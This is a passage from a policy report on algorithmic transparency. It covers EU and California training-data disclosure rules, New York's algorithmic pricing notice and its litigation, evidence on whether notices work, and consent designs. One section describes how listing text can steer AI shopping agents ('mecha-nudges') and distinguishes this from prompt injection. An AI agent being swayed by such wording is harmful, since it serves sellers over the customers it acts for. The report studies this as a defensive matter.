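| Protect a copyrighted work | 2a |
| Find out whether test questions leaked into the training data | 2a |
| Check that the data represent a population | 2b, with a large random sample, or 2c |

The laws that Shen and colleagues examined mostly stop at level 1. They found no current policy that requires membership access, so people have no general right to check whether a developer used their own data for training.

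That finding concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content. The position is slightly better for a firm's behaviour logs. Customers in the EU can already demand a copy of their personal data, which can prove that the operator holds a record of a particular order, but not that the order was used for training.

Membership access would also be much easier to provide for logs than for text, because an operator can simply check whether a table contains an order number. With text, it is unclear what counts as being in the data. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models reproduced passages even though the training data contained none of the passages' original word sequences. Lawmakers could require a delivery app to tell people whether an order is in its data now, without waiting for the research that Shen and colleagues want on language models.

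Their entry on reliable predictions looks too generous for adaptive environments. A villager could read a complete list of sources and collection methods and still not learn that the app had almost never offered villages a morning slot. Level 1 is enough only if the description covers the options the app showed people.

Shen and colleagues point out that representative data also do not guarantee fair results, because developers can give some records more influence than others. The app's operator could count each of the 2,400 experimental orders 50 times, giving them as much influence as 120,000 ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues know of no transparency rule that requires developers to disclose this weighting if they apply it in the training algorithm and not in the dataset.

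Food labels inspired many proposals for AI documentation, but they also show that disclosure rules can be poorly enforced. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI developers have another reason to be vague, because admitting they used copyrighted books exposes them to a lawsuit that may cost more than the fine for not disclosing their use.

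Disclosure rules can leave practice unchanged. After American law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because firms ran little risk by over-reporting. A developer could likewise declare that its data "may include personal information" and change nothing. Customers can punish bad practice only if they can switch to a competitor, which is impossible in a village with one delivery app. Shen and colleagues would therefore write disclosures mainly for journalists, academics and charities, who can interpret them for everyone else.

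### The EU's public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the format of the summary that the AI Act requires from makers of general-purpose models. The level of detail required varies by data source.

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest |
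| Pages collected from the web | The crawlers, the period, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content (less for small firms) |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether any exist, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
| Private datasets from brokers and others | Names only if already public; otherwise a general description |
| User data | Yes or no for chats with the model, yes or no for the firm's other services, a general description of those services, and the type of content |
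| Output of other AI models | The names of any general-purpose models on the market, and information about others |

Training data sizes come in three bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, so two models in that band could differ by a factor of 10,000 in how much text they were trained on. Providers do not have to publish the mix of sources. If they train the model on more data that affect the summary, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

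The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they collected content from a particular web domain. This voluntary disclosure is the closest the form comes to membership access.

The duty began in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Compliance was poor at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored the five documents they found against up to 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, got 93 percent for transparency. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which followed a similar structure but did not claim to be the required summary, got 33 percent and had no section on user data. The other four got full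 marks on that section, apparently because they had no user data to describe. The first summaries are therefore weak evidence of how well the form works for a firm with millions of users.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). By then the AI Accountability Lab had found pages from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, some of them only by accident (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab, where two of the January study's authors work, now lists 80 summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency* and still complains of vague and incomplete answers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its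 first formal requests on 24 August.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets before they release a system or a substantial update to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them, and whether they contain personal information. The law counts testing and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) as training.

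The state provides no template, and the law names no enforcement agency. Shen and colleagues expect the attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published statements about their training data. OpenAI's lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement covering all its generative services, including those in Search and YouTube, which says that some datasets include personal information. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's statement the most detailed, but considered none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's data or copyright.

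Another developer, xAI, published a similarly broad summary and sued to block the law. It argues that the law is too vague, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI, faulting the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeal court heard the case on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

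### Why both laws miss behaviour logs

Neither law requires the delivery app's operator to publish anything about the two years of orders, because the app's slot-picking software is neither a general-purpose model nor a generative one.

In California this resulted from a late change. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) analysed the bill's June version, which applied to AI systems in general and would probably have covered the app. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to evaluate and hire workers, which does not require generative AI. Industry groups objected that the definition was too broad and that only high-risk systems should face such duties. The Senate then limited the bill to generative AI. Earlier amendments had replaced "a description" of each dataset with "a high-level summary".

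The EU's disclosure duty has always been part of its rules for general-purpose models, and copyright shaped much of the form. A publisher can search a list of domain names for its own site. Copyright doesn't cover a customer's decision to accept soya milk, and a customer looking for their orders would find at most a ticked box. The form also leaves out live inputs unless the model learns from them, and its user-data section excludes customer data that a firm uses to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

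A company that runs both a social network and a chatbot must therefore say whether users' posts trained the chatbot, but need not disclose the clicks that trained its feed. The app's operator might have to publish a disclosure in California if it fine-tuned its complaints chatbot on past complaints. Popular AI notes that "developer" includes firms that substantially modify a system, though Shen and colleagues read the final amendments as limiting the duty to the original developer. Either way, the duty would not cover the slots.

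### What secrecy and privacy justify

Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold details about some kinds of data than others. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources would show rivals what to collect. That is plausible for purchased data, because a competitor that learned the name of the app's data broker could buy the same file. The argument is weak for behaviour logs, because grocers already know that past orders are useful, and learning that the app has 2 million of them would not give a rival access to any. Yet the EU form asks for very little information about user data.

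Firms also claim secrecy over information about other people. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the campaign group CAIDP, which supports AB 2013, accuses xAI of treating personal data it obtained from others as its own trade secret. Whatever the courts decide about xAI, an operator should not keep a score describing a customer secret from that customer merely because the operator calculated it. The operator has a stronger case for keeping its method of calculation secret.

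Privacy concerns limit who should see personal data more than how operators can describe it. Grocery orders can reveal pregnancy, illness or religion, and removing names does little to protect the only household in a village that buys gluten-free baby food. Operators should therefore give researchers totals, with small groups merged, or let them work on a sample under supervision.

Membership access also needs different rules for logs than for published work. Anyone can ask whether a model learned from a novel without harming its author. But if anyone could ask whether the app had trained on orders from a particular address, an abusive former partner could use it to find out who lived there, so only the account holder should be able to ask. Answering account holders still requires the operator to keep a link between people and training records, which it might otherwise have deleted to protect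 them. The operator could limit this privacy risk by keeping a list of order numbers apart from the orders themselves and deleting the list when it retires the model.

### A data statement at three levels of detail

The version for customers covers all the data that affect them, with one warning:

> We used two years of customers' orders, and experiments, to train the software that chooses which delivery slots and substitutes to offer you. It also uses your address, your basket, a purchased estimate of incomes in your postcode, and our prediction of how much you care about price. Our complaints chatbot runs on another firm's model. We have rarely offered morning slots in villages, so we may underestimate how many people there want them. Your account page shows what we predict about you and whether we trained on your orders.

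The version for researchers adds numbers and collection methods:

> Our behaviour logs cover 2 million orders by 90,000 customers and include the slots on screen each time. We have no records of people who left without ordering. Villages account for 6 percent of orders and of customers. In an experiment, we offered a morning slot at random in 2,400 of 120,000 village orders, and customers took it 600 times. We did not offer it in the rest. We buy average income by postcode from a data broker, updated yearly, and use it in training and at checkout. We infer a price score for each customer from their use of discounts, and new versions of the software learn from earlier scores. We also fine-tuned a general-purpose model, [name and version], on 30,000 past complaints. The provider's summary is at [link].

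The regulator receives both of these, and a confidential supplement:

> Last week's training run used order table 118, which you can inspect at our office. We counted each experimental order 50 times. We have attached the broker's name and contract. The price score correctly predicts discount use for 71 percent of town customers and 58 percent of villagers. You can look up any order number in the list of records we used.

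A customer could discover that the app had scored them as indifferent to price and complain if the score was wrong. They could also check whether the operator had trained on their orders, which gives them the membership access that Shen and colleagues found missing from current law. A villager who had assumed the vans never came in the morning would have a reason to ask for a morning slot. But none of them could tell from this version how badly the app had misjudged villages.

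A researcher could calculate that 25 percent of villagers took a morning slot when offered one, and ask why the app still offers so few. Because the ordinary logs omit people who left without ordering, the researcher would suspect that the logs understate demand for morning slots. The researcher would also see that the software learns from its own price scores, but would need a sample of the records to find out whether early mistakes persist.

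The regulator could rerun the calculation without the extra weight on experimental orders and see how many villages would lose their morning slots. It could ask why the price score works much worse for villagers, and whether they miss discounts as a result. With the broker's name, it could find out how the broker estimated people's incomes and whether the broker obtained the underlying data lawfully.

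## What to tell the person affected, and whether notices work

The delivery app's formula and data statement are on pages that customers have to look for. The checkout, where the software's choices affect them, has room for only a sentence or two. New York now dictates the wording of one such sentence, but it covers only prices.

### New York's eleven words

Under New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since 10 November 2025, some sellers must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, in *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*, call it the first law to require a prominent disclosure of this kind. The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) reproduces the Act. A seller must display the notice if:

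- an algorithm sets the price of a specific product or service;
- the price fluctuates with conditions;
- the algorithm uses personal data, meaning any data that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device;
- the seller shows the price to a consumer in New York, using data about that consumer.

An algorithm here is any automated process that follows rules, so both a simple coupon rule and a neural network count. The notice must appear on or near the price, at the same time and in the same medium, and the average consumer must be able to see and understand it easily.

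Suppose the delivery app opens in New York and charges one customer four times as much for delivery as a neighbour, because it predicts that the first customer cares less about price. Both would see the same notice next to their fees.

The Act exempts insurers, many financial firms, and offers to existing subscribers below their contract price. Ride-hailing firms need no notice if they use a passenger's location only to calculate the fare from distance and time. Grocery deliveries have no such exception, so an app that charged by distance from the depot might have to display the notice, even though few people would object to the practice.

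Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first send a letter that gives the seller time to comply. If the seller keeps violating the Act, a court can order it to stop without proof that anyone lost money, and can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. A seller that corrects its pages by the deadline therefore faces little risk of a penalty, so it has less incentive to comply before a letter arrives.

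The notice leaves out the objective, the kinds of data, whether the data raised or lowered the price, and what other people pay. The app could also hide the Saturday slot, reorder the substitutes and tick a box in advance without telling anyone.

### Instacart and random prices

The first known dispute under the Act involves the grocery delivery platform Instacart. Consumer Reports and two other groups reported that many Instacart shoppers were unknowingly taking part in AI-enabled experiments that could charge them up to 23 percent more. According to the law firm Proskauer, Attorney General Letitia James's office wrote to Instacart on 8 January 2026 about its compliance with the Act.

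Instacart had a notice on a page linked from some retailers' front pages. MediaPost's *New York AG Questions Instacart Over Pricing* reports that the attorney general's office doubted whether this was "clear and conspicuous" and found no notice on pages that displayed prices. According to *Amidst uncertainty from FTC states zero in on dynamic and algorithmic pricing*, the office's letter said that product pages and category pages both need one. Godoy (2026) reports in *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* that Attorney General James also asked how Instacart chose customers for the experiments, and that Instacart replied that it believed it was in full compliance.

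According to a letter from House Oversight Democrats, Instacart denies using personal or demographic data in the experiments and says it assigned prices at random, based on product category and location. If that is right, two shoppers could pay different prices for the same product and the Act would entitle neither to a notice. The attorney general might reply that software normally has to store which account or device is in which group, and that this record is personal data under the Act's broad definition. The wording could support either reading. A notice that said "other customers may pay less" would be useful in both cases.

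The EU's notice is closer to that. Under Article 6 of the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader selling online must tell consumers, before a contract binds them, if it personalised the price by automated decision-making. The directive does not prescribe any wording or require a notice beside every price, so a line at the checkout could be enough. The duty does not cover prices that respond only to market demand, or passenger transport, so airlines are exempt. "Personalised" at least suggests that someone else may pay a different price, but neither law entitles a customer to find out how different, or what the seller was trying to achieve. A price assigned at random might also fall outside the EU duty.

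### The retailers' free-speech challenge

The National Retail Federation, an American trade association, sued in July 2025, before the Act took effect. It argued that New York was violating the First Amendment by compelling its members to speak. The outcome depended largely on which of two tests applied. A state that restricts commercial speech must usually show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Courts are more lenient when a state only makes sellers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, such a rule must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

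On 8 October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, applied the lenient test and dismissed the case.

| The retailers' objection | Judge Rakoff's answer |
|---|---|
| Shoppers will wrongly assume that the store used sensitive data, such as their income or health, to raise the price | The sentence is literally true of every seller that has to display it, and claims about how shoppers will react are speculation |
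| It forces sellers to take sides in a public debate | Whether a seller uses such pricing is not itself controversial, and sellers can still defend the practice |
| It does not correct any deceptive advertising | The lenient test also covers facts that matter to buyers; courts have applied it to calorie counts on menus |
| The harm is hypothetical | The state needs no empirical data, and the retailers admit that their members use such pricing |
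| It takes up space on the screen | One sentence in any font leaves sellers plenty of room |
| It exempts insurers and some financial firms | A disclosure law need not address every part of a problem, and other rules already cover these firms |

The retailers are right that the notice does not distinguish a coupon from a surcharge, or the contents of a shopping cart from an estimate of someone's income, but that is a reason to make the notice more informative. The Act already lets sellers add more detail. A café could write, "We used your purchase history to give you your tenth coffee free."

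The ruling is also not evidence that the notice works, because New York did not have to show that it would. MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law* quotes the state as arguing in its appeal brief that the notice helps consumers "investigate and identify whether they are being charged fairly". That overstates what an eleven-word notice can do, because consumers may investigate but cannot identify an unfair price without knowing what others pay.

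The retailers appealed on 31 October 2025, arguing that the judge should have heard evidence about shoppers' reactions before choosing a test. The New York Attorney General filed the state's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) on 10 February. The appeal court had not set a date for argument by then, and the Act was still in force in September.

If Rakoff's reasoning survives, it should support a law that requires operators to state their objective, because "We chose this price to raise our profit" is also a fact about the seller's own conduct. Such a law would be harder to defend if it required a judgement such as "this price exploits you", which is not purely factual. A long notice would also be a risk because it might drown out what the seller wants to say, which the Supreme Court has treated as an undue burden.

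Other recent rulings fit this pattern only roughly, and courts have not upheld every law presented as a transparency measure. Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reports that a federal judge upheld a New York law requiring social media companies to reveal details of their content-moderation policies. But Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* reports that the Second Circuit, the court hearing the retailers' appeal, struck down a New York City law requiring delivery apps to share customer data with restaurants.

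### Other states prefer bans

Connecticut has written its own notice, "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", and permits similar wording. The legislature revised the law several times in 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* gives the start date as 1 July 2027. Connecticut will generally ban retailers and delivery services from setting personalised prices, and the notice applies to online sales by other businesses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), sellers that display the notice must also tell consumers about their rights under the state's privacy law.

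Limiting the notice to "increased" prices addresses the retailers' complaint about coupons, but it raises the question of which price to compare with. Connecticut requires no notice for a discounted price or a "bona fide market price". Suppose a hotel lists a room at $300 and uses personal data to offer it to one guest for $280 and another for $200. If both offers count as discounts, neither guest sees a notice, though one pays $80 more. A seller that gives nearly everyone a discount could avoid the notice almost entirely. Stating the range of prices that customers actually pay would prevent this.

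Elsewhere, lawmakers have mostly moved from notices to bans. Maryland dropped a broad disclosure duty from an earlier version of its bill. Since October 2026, it has prohibited large food shops and delivery services from using personal data to charge someone more for untaxed food, with exceptions. New Jersey will ban personalised grocery prices from August 2027, even when they are lower, also with exceptions. *Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing* (Genn, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalties there at up to $50,000 per violation. Customers will also be able to sue.

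In June 2026 the New York legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the state's disclosure duty with a broad ban on surveillance pricing. Business groups say the bill would prevent some discounts, which Attorney General Letitia James's office disputes. Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding on 19 November whether to sign it, according to Clark (2026) in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*. The New York City Council had voted 44 to 5 for a city ban a week earlier, and Seattle adopted one in October, according to Smalley (2026) in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

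These bans still depend on disclosure. New Jersey allows a discount if the seller states clearly and publicly who qualifies and offers it to everyone who does. A shopper can then see how to get the lower price, which is more useful than learning that an algorithm was involved.

Bans may also be harder to defend in court than disclosure duties. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) describes a 29 September ruling on RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Judge Valerie Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech and temporarily blocked part of New York's law against using them, though she called it a "close call". Devlin thinks the One Fair Price Act could face the same problem. Rakoff reasoned that a disclosure duty, by contrast, "imposes no restriction whatsoever on the free flow of ideas". A state that loses its ban might therefore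 have to return to notices.

Federal policy also leans towards disclosure. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, said in a proposed policy statement that it could not ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, but that businesses may be breaking existing law if they do not tell consumers how they use personal data to set a price. Explaining how the data is used takes more detail than New York's sentence gives.

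### Noticing, understanding and choosing differently

A customer may miss a notice, see it without understanding it, or understand it and make the same choice anyway. The last outcome isn't necessarily a failure, because someone may know that a neighbour pays less for delivery and still want the groceries tonight.

Few people look for information that is a click away. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. This is strong evidence against relying on a linked notice like Instacart's, but much weaker evidence against a sentence beside the price.

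The most relevant experiments on personalised prices are also discouraging. The OECD tested notices in Ireland and Chile for *The Effects of Online Disclosure About Personalised Pricing on Consumers* (2021). The notices did little to help participants recognise and understand personalised pricing, and had no statistically significant effect on what they bought. If most participants didn't understand the notices, the experiments can't show how understanding them would have affected their purchases.

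Other researchers have made sure people knew about an influence, then measured whether it still worked. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default already selected. Some participants learned about the default before choosing, and others learned afterwards and could revise their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

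In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which a default amount encouraged people to contribute to cutting carbon emissions. Some participants learned that the default might influence them, some learned its purpose, and some learned both. The default raised contributions, and none of the three disclosures significantly changed its effect. This result gives little support to Yeung's expectation that an honest sign would weaken the cafeteria's nudge.

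This is good news for a government that wants people to save energy, because it can disclose a nudge without making it much less effective. But it also means that knowing about an influence may do little to protect customers from a profit-seeking app. Both studies tested influences that many people would consider harmless or worthwhile, however, and customers might resist more if the stated purpose were the operator's profit.

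One reason disclosure may not help is that people do not think about what they wanted before they saw the default. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar found that consumers considered disclosed defaults more ethical but were still influenced by them. Asking people to state their preferences reduced that influence more effectively. The delivery app could ask "When would suit you best?" before it displays any slots.

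Labels on AI-written text can also inform people without changing how they respond. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

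That result is consistent with people judging an argument on its merits, because who wrote an argument need not affect whether it is sound. Prices are different because the right fact can help a customer decide what to do. "Other customers pay €1 for this slot" gives the customer a reason to wait, complain or shop elsewhere, while "an algorithm set this price" suggests no particular action. The experiments did not test notices that supply a comparison, so they are weaker evidence against those than against notices that announce an influence.

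### Readers other than the customer

The usual defence of notices that most people don't read is that a few experts can read them and act for everyone else. Journalists can report on a notice, rivals can advertise that they don't need one, and regulators can check it against the firm's records.

The Instacart case supports part of this. Consumer groups uncovered the price experiments without a notice on each price. But because of the Act, the attorney general could then ask specifically why the pages with prices had no notice. A duty to disclose can therefore help a regulator even when shoppers ignore the notices.

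Expert readers, however, need more than a uniform sentence. Someone could count how many of a shop's pages carry New York's eleven words and rank shops by the result, but the ranking would not distinguish a shop that rewards regular customers from one that charges more when it thinks someone is desperate. Sellers might also put the notice on every page to be safe, as food firms did when they declared sesame, and readers would then learn nothing from the count.

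Regulators can also demand information that no notice contains. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to answer detailed questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. This power reduces the need to put everything in the notice. Customers need the facts that affect the choice they are making, and the notice can link to the value model and the data statement for everyone else.

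### When software does the shopping

Some readers are now AI agents that shop for people. They can read every notice without losing patience, which removes the most common reason notices fail. But their choices also depend on how sellers present options.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without materially worsening the choice for humans. It can be accidental, for example if a seller adds "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A human already reading the reviews may ignore the phrase, while an agent may give it a lot of weight. Frey and Ethayarajh distinguish mecha-nudges from prompt injection, which acts directly on the model and often removes its options, and from search engine optimisation, which changes what humans see but leaves the decision to them.

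They looked for mecha-nudges in more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini, standing in for ChatGPT, select or pass over each listing. They then trained versions of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict those decisions with or without the listing's text. They did this separately for listings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

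The measure is how much the text improves the prediction:

information in bits = log₂(probability with the text) − log₂(probability without it)

The model assigns both probabilities to the decision the agent actually made. If it gives that decision a probability of 0.5 without the text and 0.8 with the text, the text supplies log₂(0.8) − log₂(0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits. The score is negative when the text makes the prediction worse.

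After ChatGPT's release, the average rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40 percent of the largest possible increase. In the example, that is roughly like raising the probability with the text from 0.80 to 0.88. The increase shrank over the following year and grew again in late 2024, when ChatGPT became able to search live listings. Frey and Ethayarajh found no such shift in a comparison using regulated text, or in categories such as art, where buyers dislike the use of AI. Sellers' use of AI to write listings did not explain the increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in how useful the listings were to them.

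The evidence is observational, so it does not establish that sellers set out to influence agents. A higher score means only that the text makes the agent's decision more predictable, and that decision may be to reject the product. However, listings with higher scores had more reviews after ChatGPT's release, but not before it. Frey and Ethayarajh use the number of reviews as a rough measure of sales.

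Software agents acting for customers also read notices, so an operator could word a notice to influence them. "We selected this slot for high customer satisfaction" might look like harmless padding to a person but persuade their agent. A machine-readable notice should therefore consist of fixed fields with defined units and leave no room for praise. It should also contain the same facts as the human version, so an operator cannot tell the agent one objective and the customer another.

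Even when a notice uses fixed fields, the rest of the screen can influence an agent. Frey and Ethayarajh cite experiments by Cherep and colleagues suggesting that AI agents are more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for humans. An agent that accepts a ticked box because it is ticked needs to be told that the operator ticked it to raise profit, and its developer has to make it use that information. One way to test a notice is to give an agent the same offers several times, varying only the wording. If its choices change, the wording is affecting them.

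New York's Act may already require a notice that agents can read, because the notice must be in the same medium as the price. If the app sends its prices to a shopping agent as data, it arguably has to send the notice as data too. But the notice must be understandable to the average consumer, and the Act defines a consumer as a human being, so a data field alone would probably not be enough if the person also sees the price.

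### A notice for the delivery app

The app needs several short notices, each beside the choice it explains. If the customer pays €4 for delivery, the one next to the fee could read:

> Delivery in this slot costs you €4. Other customers in your area pay between €1 and €4. We set your fee using our prediction of how much you care about price, to raise our profit on your order.

In New York, the operator would have to add the state's sentence. Above the list of slots, customers would read, "We chose these 6 of our 20 free slots, and their order, to raise our profit on your order." Beside the box for accepting substitutes, they would read, "We tick this for everyone because it raises our profit."

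The range of fees must cover enough customers that it does not reveal what one neighbour pays. The operator should also calculate the range from fees people actually paid, because a list price that nobody pays would make everyone's fee look like a bargain.

A shopping agent would receive the same facts in fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Delivery fee for this customer | €4.00 |
| Fees others in the area paid for this slot | €1.00 to €4.00 |
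| Personal data used to set the fee | Predicted price sensitivity |
| Slots shown, out of those free | 6 of 20 |
| Substitution box | Ticked in advance for all customers |
| Objective for all of these | Profit per order |

The operator should test the notice before relying on it. It could randomly show some customers New York's sentence, others the fuller notice, and a third group neither. After checkout, it could briefly survey customers on whether they saw a notice about the fee and whether someone else could pay less for the same slot. It could then use order records to compare the groups' choices. If 30 percent of customers normally accept the €4 slot, the operator would need about 3,550 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 27 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

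If few customers remember the notice, the operator should move it or make it larger. If they remember it but do not realise that others pay less, the operator should reword it. If they understand it and still pay €4, the operator should use the survey to ask them why. Some will say the slot is worth it. Villagers may say that no other shop delivers, and rewording the notice cannot change that.

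## When to ask for consent or offer an off switch

A customer can understand the notice beside the €4 delivery fee and still have no way to refuse the pricing it describes. Lawmakers can go beyond disclosure by requiring the operator to offer an off switch or get the customer's consent first, or by banning the practice.

### Five designs and what each assumes

| Design | If the person does nothing | What it assumes about the person |
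|---|---|---|
| Notice only | The practice continues | They can protect themselves by shopping elsewhere or acting differently |
| Opt-out | The practice continues | They will find the switch and care enough to use it |
| Opt-in | The software waits for a yes or a no | They understand the question and can refuse without losing the service |
| Off by default | The practice stays off, and nobody asks | Those who would like it will go and look for it |
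| Prohibition | The practice never starts | Hardly anyone would want it if they understood it, or a choice would not protect them |

New York's price notice is an example of the weakest design. Opt-in and off-by-default rules look alike because both start with the practice turned off. But an opt-in rule lets the operator interrupt people to ask for consent, and the operator chooses the timing, the wording and the size of the buttons.

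The less harmful default depends on how many people want the feature. Suppose the delivery app introduces a streak that gives customers points for ordering every week and takes the points away if they miss one. Out of 1,000 customers, 300 would like this and 700 would not, but only 10 percent of each group ever change a setting. Having the streak on by default would leave 630 people with a feature they do not want, while having it off would leave 270 without one they would have liked.

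Off by default is therefore better if both mistakes are equally bad, but they may not be. If missing the streak costs a customer €3 in lost discounts and having it unwillingly costs €1 in needless purchases, off by default costs customers 270 × €3 = €810 and on by default costs them 630 × €1 = €630, so the streak should start on. Opt-in avoids both mistakes if people's answers reflect what they want, but it requires 1,000 interruptions.

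### Consent and objection in data protection law

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In *Planet49* (2019), a case about an online lottery, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Nobody can tell whether someone who left the box ticked had read the text beside it.

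Consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data. An operator that relies on its "legitimate interests" instead does not have to ask, but people have a right to object. The operator must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds to continue. If the objection is to direct marketing, it must always stop. The same personalisation can therefore be opt-in or opt-out, depending on which ground the operator picks.

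The rules are stricter for the serious automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The operator may make them only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the operator relies on the contract or on consent, the person can also give their own view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

Consent is not freely given if people who refuse lose something they need. A villager whose only grocery service requires consent does not have a real choice, so its operator should offer the same deliveries to people who refuse.

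### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. The profiled version can remain the default, so users may have to opt out.

A system can keep its objective after its operator removes profiling. A feed that shows everyone in Ireland the week's most-watched videos uses no profile, but its operator may have designed it to maximise time spent. The delivery app could stop using a customer's past orders and still list first the slot that fills a half-empty van.

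The option is also of little use if it does not last. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, but switched them back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice and to make the option easy to reach. It gave Meta two weeks, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The court considered that a setting which keeps reverting undermines users' autonomy and is a manipulative design that the DSA prohibits. Meta said it would appeal.

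Meta had a commercial reason to prefer the profiled feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months in 2020. The users spent substantially less time on both services. This does not show which feed they preferred, since people may spend less time on a feed because it bores them or because they find it easier to stop.

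Figures on how many people choose the non-profiled option would help, but Article 38 does not require platforms to publish them. Published figures would also be ambiguous, because if 2 percent of users switch, the other 98 percent may be content or may never have seen the switch. A regulator could distinguish these explanations by having the platform ask a random sample of users directly which option they want.

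### What cookie banners taught

Research on cookie banners shows how the design of a consent request affects the answer. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues ran an experiment with 40 participants. Removing the button for rejecting all cookies from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. They also examined the consent tools on popular British websites and found that only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements they had derived from European law.

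Forty people is a small sample, but a much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the banners that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German website. Visitors accepted tracking more often when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Utz and colleagues concluded that fewer than 0.1 percent would agree to third-party cookies if sites turned every option off by default and asked about each purpose separately.

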